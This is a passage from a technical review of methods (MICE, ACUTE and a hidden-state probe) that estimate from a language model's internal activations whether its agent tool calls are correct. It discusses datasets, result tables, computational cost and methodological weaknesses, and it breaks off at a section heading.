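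The early layers may contain useful information even though their drafts look random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that the logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were already in the format that the output layer needs. When it isn't, the result can be nonsense even if the information is there. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on several families of models. With BLOOM and a small OPT model, for example, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read.

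Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned linear correction to each layer's hidden state, trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to those of the last layer. The depth at which answers settle correlated more strongly with training time when measured with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of the 11 tasks. On two tasks, the logit lens gave a negative correlation. Subramani and colleagues mention the tuned lens as an option for MICE but did not try it.

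### From drafts to a probability

MICE compares each layer's draft with the final call using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A separate language model, DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli, turns every token of both texts into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. A draft can therefore score well even if its words are in a different order or differ slightly from those of the call. Subramani and colleagues first tried comparing the layers' token probabilities directly, but BERTScore worked significantly better.

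Because the score is an average, a change in one important token may barely affect it. If 19 of 20 tokens match perfectly and the other pair has a similarity of 0.6, the average is still 0.98. A draft with "venus" where the final call has "serena" might score about this high, even though the call's correctness depends on the name.

Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so there are 31 drafts to compare with the final call, and each comparison gives one number. The classifier also gets the raw confidence of the call, which makes 32 features per call, compared with the 4,096 numbers in a single hidden state. When calculating the confidence, Subramani and colleagues leave out formatting such as `Action:` and `Action Input:`, as well as anything the model wrote after the arguments.

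MICE tests two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and a random forest. Logistic regression can learn, for instance, that higher similarity at layer 28 makes a call more likely to be correct, but it gives that similarity the same weight for every call. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts calls using a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. One tree might check whether raw confidence is above 0.6 and then, only for calls where it is, whether the similarity at layer 28 is above 0.8. This lets the forest learn how features work in combination. The forest averages its trees' estimates, and the one in MICE has 1,000 trees, each up to 20 questions deep.

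### The data

The experiments use the simulated trial and error (STE) dataset, which Wang, Fang and colleagues built from 50 APIs in *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024). An API lets a program use an outside service, and here each one serves as a tool. Most look up information, such as web pages, the weather or sports results, and a few, such as WolframAlpha, solve problems. ChatGPT invented requests for each API, made calls to answer them and received the results. GPT-4 then filtered out the failures. Wang and colleagues set aside 15 examples per API as a test set and checked them by hand. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the rest to produce about 140 examples per API.

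Subramani and colleagues used 1,500 of the paraphrased examples to train MICE and 750 to choose its settings. They tested it on the 750 examples in the test set. Another 4,520 examples served as demonstrations. For each request, the language model's prompt included the eight demonstrations most similar to that request, with their reference calls. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B. At each step, the model chose its most probable token.

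MICE's exact-match labels are stricter than the scoring by Wang and colleagues, who had ChatGPT judge arguments written in ordinary language. Even with that more lenient scoring, they found about a third of the 30 GPT-4 errors they examined hard to judge. For a request about the main causes of climate change, for example, the reference call searched Wikipedia and GPT-4 searched Google, which could have worked just as well. MICE's labels therefore probably count some useful calls as wrong.

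The paraphrasing may also have made the training calls easier than the test calls. The training examples and the demonstrations come from the same original requests, at most 45 per API. Unless Subramani and colleagues kept paraphrases of the same request together, some training prompts would have included a demonstration that reworded the request and gave the right answer, which no test prompt did. Any estimator trained on these examples would then be somewhat overconfident on the test set, although the low calibration errors suggest that the effect was small.

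### Gains at medium and high risk

These are the test-set results for Llama3-8B. ETCU is the average net reward per proposed call, and the penalty for running a wrong call is 1/9, 1 or 9 times the reward for a correct one. HRE and NWKR are the two baselines that adjust raw confidence using past results. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

| | Raw confidence | HRE | NWKR | MICE, logistic regression | MICE, random forest | Perfect estimator |
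|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smECE | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0 |
| ETCU, low risk | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.42 |
| ETCU, medium risk | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.42 |
| ETCU, high risk | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.42 |
| Area under ETCU | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.42 |

MICE did not improve calibration over the other trained estimators. All four had an smECE of about 0.04, and the differences between them were not significant. Raw confidence was far worse calibrated, and an agent that relied on it in the high-risk setting would have lost 0.323 per proposed call.

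MICE helps by separating correct calls from wrong ones. This gains little at low risk, where the best policy is to run almost every call. At medium risk, an agent using the random forest earned 0.100 per call, about three times as much as with HRE or NWKR. At high risk, HRE and NWKR never gave a call a high enough probability to run, so the agent earned nothing with either, compared with 0.024 per call with the random forest.

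These gains can be judged against the highest possible ETCU, which is the model's accuracy. Subramani and colleagues don't list the accuracy, but one can work it out from the low-risk scores. Four estimators have the same score, 0.356, which suggests that the agent ran every call. If the accuracy is a, running every call at low risk earns a − (1 − a)/9. Setting this equal to 0.356 gives an accuracy of about 0.42, or 315 correct calls out of 750.

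The random forest therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible score at medium risk, and HRE and NWKR less than a tenth. At high risk, the random forest scored 0.024, only about 6% of the possible score. That amounts to 18 points over the whole test set, where a correct call earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. The agent could have got this by running, for example, 18 correct calls and no wrong ones, or 36 correct and 2 wrong. Two more wrong calls would have brought the total to zero.

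The other two models gave similar results. At medium risk, the random forest scored 0.072 with Llama3.1-8B and 0.071 with Llama3.2-3B, while neither baseline scored more than 0.017. At high risk, it scored 0.023 and 0.013, compared with 0 for the baselines. The high-risk gain was statistically significant for the two 8B models but not for the 3B model. Subramani and colleagues write that the medium-risk gain was significant for all three models, but their results table marks the Llama3-8B gain as significant only against NWKR.

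"High risk" here refers only to the size of the penalty. The calls were mostly harmless lookups, so the experiment doesn't show how well MICE would detect a wrong payment or deletion.

The baselines are also rather weak. In the later overview of this work, Subramani notes that HRE and NWKR tended to collapse into base-rate estimators, and their scores are consistent with this. With an accuracy of 0.42, a base-rate estimator would have an area under ETCU of 0.104, nearly as high as the 0.110 of HRE and the 0.118 of NWKR. On this dataset, raw confidence contained little information about which calls were correct, even after correction.

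### What the layers add

Subramani and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to the classifiers for Llama3-8B. Raw confidence was the most important single feature, about three times as important as any other in the random forest and about twice as important in the logistic regression. They then retrained the classifiers with some of the features removed. These are the areas under ETCU for the random forest:

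| Features | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence only | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.010 |
| First half of the layers and raw confidence | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Second half of the layers and raw confidence | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| All layers, without raw confidence | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Everything | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

Raw confidence probably does so badly in the first row because a random forest is a bad tool for a single feature. Trees up to 20 questions deep can divide the calls so finely that they memorize individual training examples, which makes the probabilities too extreme. Logistic regression with raw confidence alone reached 0.120 on Llama3-8B, about the same as NWKR.

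In the fourth row, the random forest didn't use raw confidence but still beat NWKR on all three models, by 0.129 to 0.118, 0.095 to 0.063 and 0.095 to 0.057. This is evidence that the layers contain useful information that raw confidence doesn't. Adding raw confidence to the layers helped a little for the two 8B models and not at all for the 3B model.

Later layers were more useful than earlier ones for the two 8B models, which fits the hypothesis. For the 3B model, earlier layers were more useful with both kinds of classifier. The difference in usefulness between early and late layers was fairly small in every case, even though the early drafts look like random text.

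How much the layers help depends on the classifier. With logistic regression on Llama3-8B, adding all the layers to raw confidence only raised the area from 0.120 to 0.125. The random forest reached 0.144 with the same features, so most of the benefit seems to come from combinations of features that a simple weighted sum can't use.

These results don't directly confirm that gradually formed calls are more reliable. At some layers, the drafts of correct calls were slightly more similar to the final call than the drafts of wrong calls were. But Subramani and colleagues found no clear pattern in how the classifiers weighted the layers, and they suspect the data may not be enough to determine the weights. A direct test would compare calls with the same raw confidence and check whether those that changed late were wrong more often.

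MICE needs a moderate number of labelled calls. Subramani and colleagues trained the estimators for Llama3-8B on random subsets of the training data, from 25 to 750 calls, and repeated this 100 times. With 150 calls or fewer, NWKR was best, but it has only one feature to learn from, so it soon stops improving. With 300 calls, the random forest was better than NWKR trained on all 1,500. A developer with only a hundred labelled calls would do better to correct raw confidence with NWKR, which also doesn't need access to hidden states.

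### Tools the estimator has not seen

Developers often add new tools to an agent, and at first they have no labelled calls for them. To simulate this, Subramani and colleagues trained 50 versions of each MICE classifier, each on calls to 49 APIs, and tested each version only on calls to the remaining API. They then combined the results for all 50 APIs. They fitted HRE and NWKR on the full training set, including calls to the API being tested.

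These are the areas under ETCU, with the base-rate row calculated from each model's approximate accuracy:

| Estimator | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| NWKR | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Random forest, all APIs in training | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Random forest, API not in training | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Logistic regression, API not in training | 0.114 | 0.061 | 0.064 |

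On unseen APIs, the random forest lost most or all of its advantage. Subramani and colleagues report that MICE was statistically indistinguishable from HRE and NWKR. For two of the three models, the random forest scored slightly below the base rate. At high risk it scored −0.016, −0.008 and −0.068, so the agent would have done better to run nothing. Logistic regression declined less, but its advantage was smaller to begin with.

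In the abstract, Subramani and colleagues state that MICE "can generalize zero-shot to unseen APIs", meaning without training examples for those APIs. This is true only in the weak sense that MICE does about as well on them as much simpler methods. The improvement over those methods, which is the reason to use MICE, did not carry over. For a new tool, a developer could use NWKR and get about the same result without reading any activations. In the overview, Subramani describes the result more cautiously, as performance comparable to the baselines with a wider spread of probabilities. A wider spread is useful only if the high probabilities go to correct calls, and the negative scores at high risk suggest that they often went to incorrect ones.

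The test was also easier than handling a truly new tool would be. The classifier's training data left out the API being tested, but the demonstrations in the language model's prompt came from a set that covers all 50 APIs. If a tool were missing from both the training data and the demonstrations, the drafts might look different.

The drop may have happened because MICE partly learns which tools the model is bad at using. Suppose the model gets 80% of its weather calls right but only 10% of its train timetable calls. If calls to each API have a typical pattern of similarity across the layers, the random forest could identify the API from that pattern and give a probability close to the model's usual accuracy for it. This would work well for the 50 APIs in the training data but fail for a new one, as happened in the experiment. The probability would also depend little on whether the call formed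 gradually.

Scoring each call by the model's past accuracy on that API would help show how much of MICE's advantage on familiar tools comes from judging individual calls. This baseline needs no activations, only the 30 labelled training calls that exist for each API, but Subramani and colleagues don't report it. Another explanation is that patterns in the layers differ between tools, and that 49 tools are too few to learn what they have in common.

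### Cost and other limits

Subramani and colleagues tested MICE only with Llama models, on one task and one dataset. The models got most of the calls wrong by the exact-match standard, so it is uncertain whether the same features would pick out errors in a model that rarely makes them. The method also requires access to hidden states and assumes they are the same size in every layer. Subramani and colleagues don't claim to have found the best features, since there are many other ways to turn the drafts into text, align them with the call and compare them.

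The main practical problem is the extra computation, because the logit lens needs an additional multiplication by the unembedding matrix at each layer. For Llama3-8B, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this matrix contains about 525 million numbers. Applying it at 31 more layers takes about 16 billion multiplications for each token of the call, roughly twice as many as the model needs to generate the token.

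BERTScore then requires running DeBERTa on the draft from every layer. In their later ACUTE paper, Subramani and colleagues estimate that MICE makes a request take 40 to 50 times as long if the language model is the same size as DeBERTa, and they call this "computationally infeasible". The ratio should be much lower for the models they tested, which have 3 or 8 billion parameters, compared with about 750 million for DeBERTa-xlarge. But an agent would still have to wait for about 30 extra DeBERTa runs before each call. ACUTE avoids both the drafts and BERTScore by working with the activations directly.

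## ACUTE: training a classifier on the activations themselves

Subramani and colleagues published ACUTE (activation-based confidence, utility and trust estimation) in June 2026. It follows the same plan as MICE, but its classifier gets its features directly from the activations instead of from BERTScore comparisons of drafts.

### Three kinds of features

A 40-token tool call has 40 hidden states at each layer. ACUTE averages them into one vector per layer. For example, if each hidden state had only two numbers, (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2) would average to (2, 2). Subramani and colleagues tried three ways of turning these averages into features.

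The simplest approach uses the averaged vector from a single layer. They trained a separate classifier for every layer and reported the best one from each third of the layers, calling these early, mid and late.

Another option is to use the cosine similarity between each earlier layer's vector and the last layer's as features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors (2, 2) and (4, 0) are 45 degrees apart, so their similarity is about 0.71. A model with 50 layers gives 49 features. This version is the closest to MICE, but it compares vectors instead of texts.

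The third method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A vector's positions along a few of these directions can then replace its full list of numbers. ACUTE keeps 10 or 20 positions per layer. For a model with 50 layers and 4,000 numbers in each hidden state, this cuts 200,000 possible features to 500 or 1,000.

PCA doesn't use information about whether the calls were correct, so it could discard the differences between correct and incorrect calls. On Gemma-3-12B's tool calls, a couple of components explained over 95% of the variance in the first 60% of the layers, while later layers needed more. The PCA versions scored as well as the single-layer ones, so PCA seems to have kept most of the useful information.

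Averaging over tokens could hide a mistake in a single token, as it can with perplexity. The risk is smaller here, though, because the hidden states of later tokens depend on earlier ones and may also carry traces of the mistake.

### The classifier

The classifier is a random forest of 500 trees, each up to 10 questions deep. Both numbers are half those in MICE. In early experiments, logistic regression and support vector machines did slightly worse.

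The forest also gets raw confidence as a feature. This was the most important single feature in MICE, but in ACUTE, adding it to the PCA features left the area under EURO unchanged for tool calls and raised it by at most 0.002 on the other tasks.

Decision trees tend to give extreme probabilities. If three training calls end up in the same branch and all are correct, the tree gives the next call there a probability of 1. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) explain in *Random Forest Calibration* that small branches have too few examples to estimate a probability well, while large ones group together cases with different chances of being correct. They found that a well-tuned forest was calibrated at least as well as one corrected afterwards by the leading methods. Subramani and colleagues cite this result as their reason for not correcting the forest's probabilities in their main experiments.

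### The tool-calling test

The tool calls come from the dataset described in *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024). Two language models, DeepSeek-V2-Chat and Mixtral-8x22B, wrote requests and the calls that would answer them. A program removed entries with a broken format, then ran the remaining calls and removed those that failed. Another language model removed entries whose results didn't fit the request. About 60,000 entries remained, covering 3,673 APIs, compared with 50 APIs in the MICE experiments. A human check of 600 entries found minor issues in 28, according to the blog post *Practical Takeaways from “APIGen”* (2024).

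Some requests need a single call, while others require the model to choose among several tools or to write several calls at once, such as one for the weather in Palo Alto and one for Paris. ACUTE gives the whole response one probability, so it can't show which of two calls is doubtful. The dataset has no multi-turn conversations.

Subramani and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 entries for training and 1,000 for testing. The prompt contained the available tools and the request, but no worked examples. They tested six models from four families: Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, phi-4, and SmolLM3-3B. They scored the calls by "approximate exact match" but did not explain which differences from the reference call it allows.

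These are averages over the six models. HRE and NWKR again correct raw confidence using past results. The last four columns give the area under EURO, where 1 means every decision is right.

| Estimator | smECE | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| HRE | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| NWKR | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
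| ACUTE, cosine | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ACUTE, early layer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ACUTE, mid layer | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| ACUTE, late layer | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| ACUTE, 10 components | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ACUTE, 20 components | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Subramani and colleagues also report an area of 0.777 for the base-rate estimator. HRE and NWKR barely exceed that area. ACUTE with 20 components closes just over two fifths of the gap between the base rate and a perfect score.

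HRE and NWKR have lower calibration error than ACUTE because they give nearly every call about the same probability. ACUTE spreads its probabilities widely, which leaves more room for error but lets the agent treat calls differently. At a threshold of 0.5, EURO is the share of calls that the agent handles correctly, by either running a correct call or holding back an incorrect one. The medium-risk scores therefore mean about 84 good decisions per 100 calls with ACUTE and about 70 with the baselines. The best ACUTE version beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin for every model, while the differences in smECE were not significant.

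To check that the gain came from the activations, Subramani and colleagues mixed the features with random noise that had the same mean and variance. The area fell from 0.873 without noise to 0.850 with half noise, and to 0.778 with only noise, which is almost exactly the base rate.

The scores for the early, middle and late layers are probably slightly too high. For APIGen, Subramani and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set for choosing a layer. They therefore seem to have picked the best layer in each third of the model by its test score, and the highest of a dozen or more scores is partly luck. This doesn't undermine the main result, because the PCA versions use all the layers and do just as well.

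### Why every estimator scores well at high risk

Raw confidence gets a EURO score of 0.80 at high risk, close to the best ACUTE version, even though it does very poorly at low risk. This is because most of the score at high thresholds comes from not running wrong calls. If the model is right half the time, an agent that never runs any call averages 0.83 over the high-risk third.

Raw confidence is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which makes it much too low on APIGen. An agent that relies on it holds back most calls, which is nearly the right policy when the risk is high but nearly the worst when it is low.

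How much room this leaves for improvement depends on how often the model is right. Subramani and colleagues don't list the models' accuracies, but readers can estimate them from the baselines' scores at risk levels where the agent ran every call or none. The table compares 20-component ACUTE with the better of HRE and NWKR. It also includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model they tested separately.

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline, all risks | ACUTE, all risks | Baseline, high risk | ACUTE, high risk |
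|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 13% | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40% | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| phi-4 | 44% | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.864 | 0.919 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% | 0.764 | 0.870 | 0.834 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 0.795 | 0.858 | 0.690 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 0.796 | 0.849 | 0.685 | 0.795 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76% | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.718 | 0.812 |

The high-risk average of 0.88 does not show how much ACUTE's benefit differs between models. SmolLM3-3B is wrong so often that an agent can score 0.968 at high risk by running nothing, and ACUTE does not improve on that score. The Qwen models are right about three quarters of the time, so running nothing skips many correct calls, and ACUTE improves the high-risk score by 0.09 to 0.12. The gain on the Qwen models is encouraging for practical use, because a developer is unlikely to deploy an agent that gets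 most of its calls wrong.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. On tool calling, ACUTE's gain over the better baseline for this model is 0.048, the smallest in the table, and even the best ACUTE version, which uses a late layer, reaches only 0.872. These results don't support Subramani and colleagues' suggestion that ACUTE may help larger mixture-of-experts models more, but they do show that the method still works on a larger model with a different design.

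### How strong the comparison is

All the baselines in the ACUTE paper start from raw confidence, the product of the tool call's token probabilities. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, three further baselines that also map raw confidence to a new probability, scored about the same as HRE and NWKR. The experiments therefore show that activations are more informative about a tool call than raw confidence is. They don't include perplexity, token entropy, sampling consistency or stated confidence, so other output-based measures might do as well as activations.

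The product is also noisier here than it needs to be because, unlike in the MICE experiments, it includes the formatting tokens, which Subramani and colleagues found hard to identify across tasks. This weakens every baseline, since two calls that differ only in how predictable their brackets are can get different scores.

The results on the other two tasks suggest that the weakness of raw confidence explains part of the gain. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model answers with a single letter, so raw confidence is the probability of that letter. The area rose only from 0.79 with NWKR to 0.83 with the best ACUTE version on MMLU, but from 0.78 to 0.88 on tool calls.

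On SciTLDR, where the model summarizes a scientific paper in one sentence, the gain was close to zero, from 0.77 to 0.78. A summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was above 0.3, and only about 22% passed. A good summary can use different words from the reference, and the model has little information about which words the reference contains, so the activations give an estimator little to use. Changing the cutoff to 0.2 or 0.4 made little difference.

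The kinds of errors ACUTE detects also matter, but Subramani and colleagues don't break the tool-calling results down by kind. Some errors may be mere formatting problems. The prompt reminds the models to label the arguments "arguments" and not "parameters", which suggests that at least some models got this wrong. SmolLM3-3B's accuracy of 13% would also be easier to explain if many of its responses had the wrong format. A fairer test would remove every call that fails a schema check and then measure how well ACUTE sorts the rest.

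The forest may detect difficult requests instead of faulty calls. A request that needs several calls gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and the averaged activations probably reflect how many calls the response contains. A classifier trained on simple facts about the text, such as the number of calls and available tools, would show how much of the gain this explains.

The forest probably relies less on information about individual tools than MICE did. With 3,673 APIs and only 1,000 training requests, many tools in the test set probably did not appear in training. However, Subramani and colleagues don't report separate results for those tools.

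### Compared with MICE

The ACUTE paper compares ACUTE with MICE only on how much computation each needs. It gives no scores for MICE on APIGen, and the earlier MICE results come from different models, a different dataset and a different utility measure, so the published results don't show which method is more accurate.

Subramani and colleagues describe the cosine version of ACUTE as an approximation of MICE that is at least 40 times as efficient. The cosine version was the weakest ACUTE version for tool calls, with an area of 0.83 compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for the others. If the approximation is good, measuring only each layer's distance from the final one loses useful information. But two vectors can be similar when the corresponding texts are not, so MICE itself could do better or worse than the cosine version.

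The results also give little support to the idea behind MICE, that how a call forms across the layers reveals its reliability. A classifier trained on a single early layer reaches an area of 0.86 without comparing layers. On MMLU, by contrast, the score was flat over roughly the first 40% of the layers, rose steadily until about 65% and then levelled off.

### Training with few examples

Subramani and colleagues repeated the tool-calling test for Gemma-3-12B with training sets of 25 to 1,000 calls, drawing 20 random samples of each size. With only 25 labelled calls, the single-layer and PCA versions of ACUTE did better than HRE and NWKR with all 1,000. On its own dataset, MICE needed about 300 calls to overtake NWKR. Someone can label 25 calls by hand in an afternoon, so ACUTE could be useful for a new agent almost immediately.

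The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because HRE and NWKR hardly improve on the base rate for this model, even with 1,000 examples. Still, a classifier with thousands of features can learn from 25 examples only if correct and wrong calls differ in a large, regular way. That difference could be a general sign of uncertainty in the model or just a recurring formatting mistake. The experiment covers only one model.

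### Correcting the forest's probabilities

Recalibration can remove most of ACUTE's excess calibration error. Subramani and colleagues trained the forest on 80% of the training set and used the other 20% to correct its probabilities. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the old probabilities to the new ones, reduced the 20-component version's smECE from 0.054 to 0.029, averaged over all seven models, which matches NWKR's error. The area under EURO rose from 0.873 to 0.878.

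The mid-layer version improved more. Averaged across the seven models, its smECE fell from 0.063 to 0.027 and its area rose from 0.871 to 0.883. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps instead of a curve, was less reliable and slightly lowered the area for the cosine version.

These gains seem to conflict with the original reason for leaving the probabilities uncorrected. Shaker and Hüllermeier's result applies to well-tuned forests, but Subramani and colleagues describe only one setting for all their feature sets. A developer who uses ACUTE should probably set aside some labelled calls for Platt scaling.

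### The cost of running it

Qwen3-30B-A3B took an average of 15.75 seconds to generate a response on two L40S graphics processors. Running the trained forest on the 20-component features took 0.00007 seconds per response. Subramani and colleagues conclude that the added time is negligible, but their figure excludes the time a live system needs to read the hidden states, average them and calculate the components.

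Reading hidden states can be fast. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), reading all layers at one token position and applying a linear probe took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 5 to 50 milliseconds to generate one token. However, ACUTE needs the hidden states at every token of the response.

Avoiding a second model also saves memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with separate models that screen the prompt first. The smallest screening model has 780 million parameters, about the size of the DeBERTa model in MICE. Even the most elaborate probe was more than twice as fast as that setup and used 1 GB less memory.

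The harder problem is getting the activations out of the software that serves a model to many users. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents a library that does this for vLLM. To save time, vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, and the mix changes at every step. The library therefore has to work out which row of numbers belongs to which request and token. If a probe runs while the model is generating, Khatri estimates the added delay per step as:

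added delay ≈ m · (t_copy + t_probe)

Here m is the number of hidden states read in that step, t_copy is the time to copy one of them out of the graphics processor's memory, and t_probe is the time to run the probe on it. For a 40-token call from a model with 50 layers, ACUTE's PCA version would need 2,000 hidden states, or 32 MB if each has 4,000 numbers at four bytes per number. Averaging each layer's states on the graphics processor first would leave only 50 vectors to copy. ACUTE needs to run its forest only once, after the model has finished writing the call, so it doesn't interrupt generation.

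Mistakes in this step can be hard to notice. In vLLM's version of Llama-type models, each layer returns two sets of numbers, and the hidden state is their sum. If code took only the first set, a classifier trained on true hidden states would still produce a probability, but from the wrong input. Khatri's library adds the two sets and stops with an error if a layer's output has an unfamiliar form. The library relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it supports only a narrow range of versions. By default, it also does not run when vLLM splits the work among several worker processes, a common setup for large models.

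## A probe on the function name, arguments and closing token

In January 2026, Healy and three colleagues at Amazon published a probe that uses the model's last-layer hidden states from three parts of a tool call: the function name, the arguments and the token that closes the call. It keeps the three parts separate, whereas ACUTE, which came out five months later, averages the hidden states of all the tokens together.

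### The features and the classifier

For the call `forecast_weather(location="Sydney", days=5)`, the probe takes the hidden state at the first token of the function name, the average of the hidden states over the argument tokens, and the hidden state at the closing bracket. It joins these three vectors end to end:

z = [h_name, average of h_arguments, h_end]

If each hidden state had only two numbers, the states might be (1, 0) at the name, (2, 4) and (4, 0) at two argument tokens, and (0, 5) at the bracket. The arguments would average to (3, 2), and z would be (1, 0, 3, 2, 0, 5). For Llama-3.1-8B, z has 12,288 numbers.

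An unsuitable tool might affect the activations at the function name, a wrong value might affect those in the arguments, and either mistake could affect those at the closing bracket. As in ACUTE, averaging can hide a single bad value, and Healy and colleagues suggest treating each argument separately in future work.

The classifier is a small neural network with two layers. The first layer computes 512 weighted sums of the numbers in z and sets the negative ones to zero. The second combines the results into a probability:

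P(wrong call) = σ(w₂ · max(0, W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

Unlike logistic regression, this network can learn how features work in combination. Healy and colleagues train a separate network for each language model because hidden states differ between models.

### From a generated call to a decision

In use, the probe works as follows:

1. The language model writes the call as usual, and the software keeps the last layer's hidden states.
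2. The software finds the three parts of the call and builds z.
3. The network computes p, the probability that the call is wrong.
4. If p is above a threshold, the agent blocks the call, asks the user to confirm it, switches to a fallback or prompts the model to try again. Otherwise it runs the call.

Since p is the probability of an error, a threshold of 0.1 here corresponds to 0.9 in the payoff rule. Healy and colleagues try thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and keep the one that gives the most balanced performance on a validation set, rather than deriving it from payoffs. They also apply temperature scaling, which divides the score inside σ by a constant to make the probabilities more or less extreme. They report no calibration error, so it's unclear whether the probabilities are accurate enough for the payoff rule.

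### Labels from the Glaive dataset

The requests come from Glaive, a public dataset of about 113,000 conversations in which an assistant uses tools. Healy and colleagues built five agents to handle some of them, for general calculation, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. They collected 2,411 calls per model.

To label a call, Healy and colleagues remove the reference call from the conversation, keep the request and its context, and have the model write the call itself. The model's call counts as wrong if it doesn't match the reference call after normalization. An answer without a tool call also counts as wrong, but it has no function name or closing bracket, and they don't explain what the probe would read in that case.

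They describe the training as "unsupervised". The word comes from an earlier paper on false statements in ordinary text, *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Su and colleagues cut off Wikipedia articles just before a name, let a model continue, and checked whether the continuation began with the right name. This required no hand labelling, and there is plenty of Wikipedia text to use.

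The word fits tool calls less well, because someone has to supply a reference call for each request and the network then learns from labelled examples, which is ordinary supervised learning. The procedure saves people only from judging each model's calls one by one. A developer with a new tool would still have to collect requests and the correct call for each.

The labels also depend heavily on the rules for comparing calls. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) scored the same GPT-5.3-chat calls on Glaive with two checkers. The Berkeley leaderboard's checker accepted 44% of the calls, and their own accepted 88%. Their checker ignores the order of items in simple lists, for example, and lets a model omit an argument if its documented default matches the value in the reference call. Healy and colleagues don't list their normalization rules, so some of the calls they labeled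 wrong may be harmless variants.

Glaive is also repetitive. Agarwal and colleagues found only 28,817 distinct conversation texts in their 83,814 records. If copies of a text are in both the training and test sets, a probe can do well by memorizing it. The January paper gives only the proportions of its split. Three of its four authors also worked on the later *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026), which tested the same kind of probe in seven models. That paper kept examples with the same reference call in the same set, and it describes this as matching the January protocol.

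### Results on three models

These are the probe's results, with one row calculated from the numbers of correct and wrong calls:

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls | 1,824 | 1,375 | 1,667 |
| Wrong calls | 587 | 1,036 | 333 |
| Accuracy of the probe | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy of labelling every call correct | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Recall (share of wrong calls flagged) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
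| Precision (share of flagged calls that are wrong) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the probe raises few false alarms but misses almost half of the wrong calls. On Qwen-7B, it flags about 600 calls, of which about 400 are correct, so its accuracy is lower than if it had labelled every call correct. This comparison somewhat understates the probe's usefulness, because labelling every call correct catches no errors, and 400 false alarms may be acceptable when wrong calls would do serious harm.

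Healy and colleagues say in their abstract that the method is particularly good at detecting wrong parameters and unsuitable tools, but their tables don't separate the kinds of error. The missing breakdown matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, because when Yeats and colleagues ran that model on Glaive requests, about two thirds of its errors were arguments of the wrong type, which a schema check catches without a probe.

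The test set may also include calls from the training set. Healy and colleagues say they used 60% of the calls for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which would leave about 480 of the 2,411 calls for the test set. Yet the results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B cover 2,411 calls each, and those for Qwen-7B cover 2,000. If most of these calls were used for training, the scores are probably too high. The network has at least 1.5 million weights, enough to memorize a lot about roughly 1,400 training calls. The scores are modest, so it probably didn't memorize very much, but confirming this would require results on calls that weren't used in training.

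### Comparison with three samples

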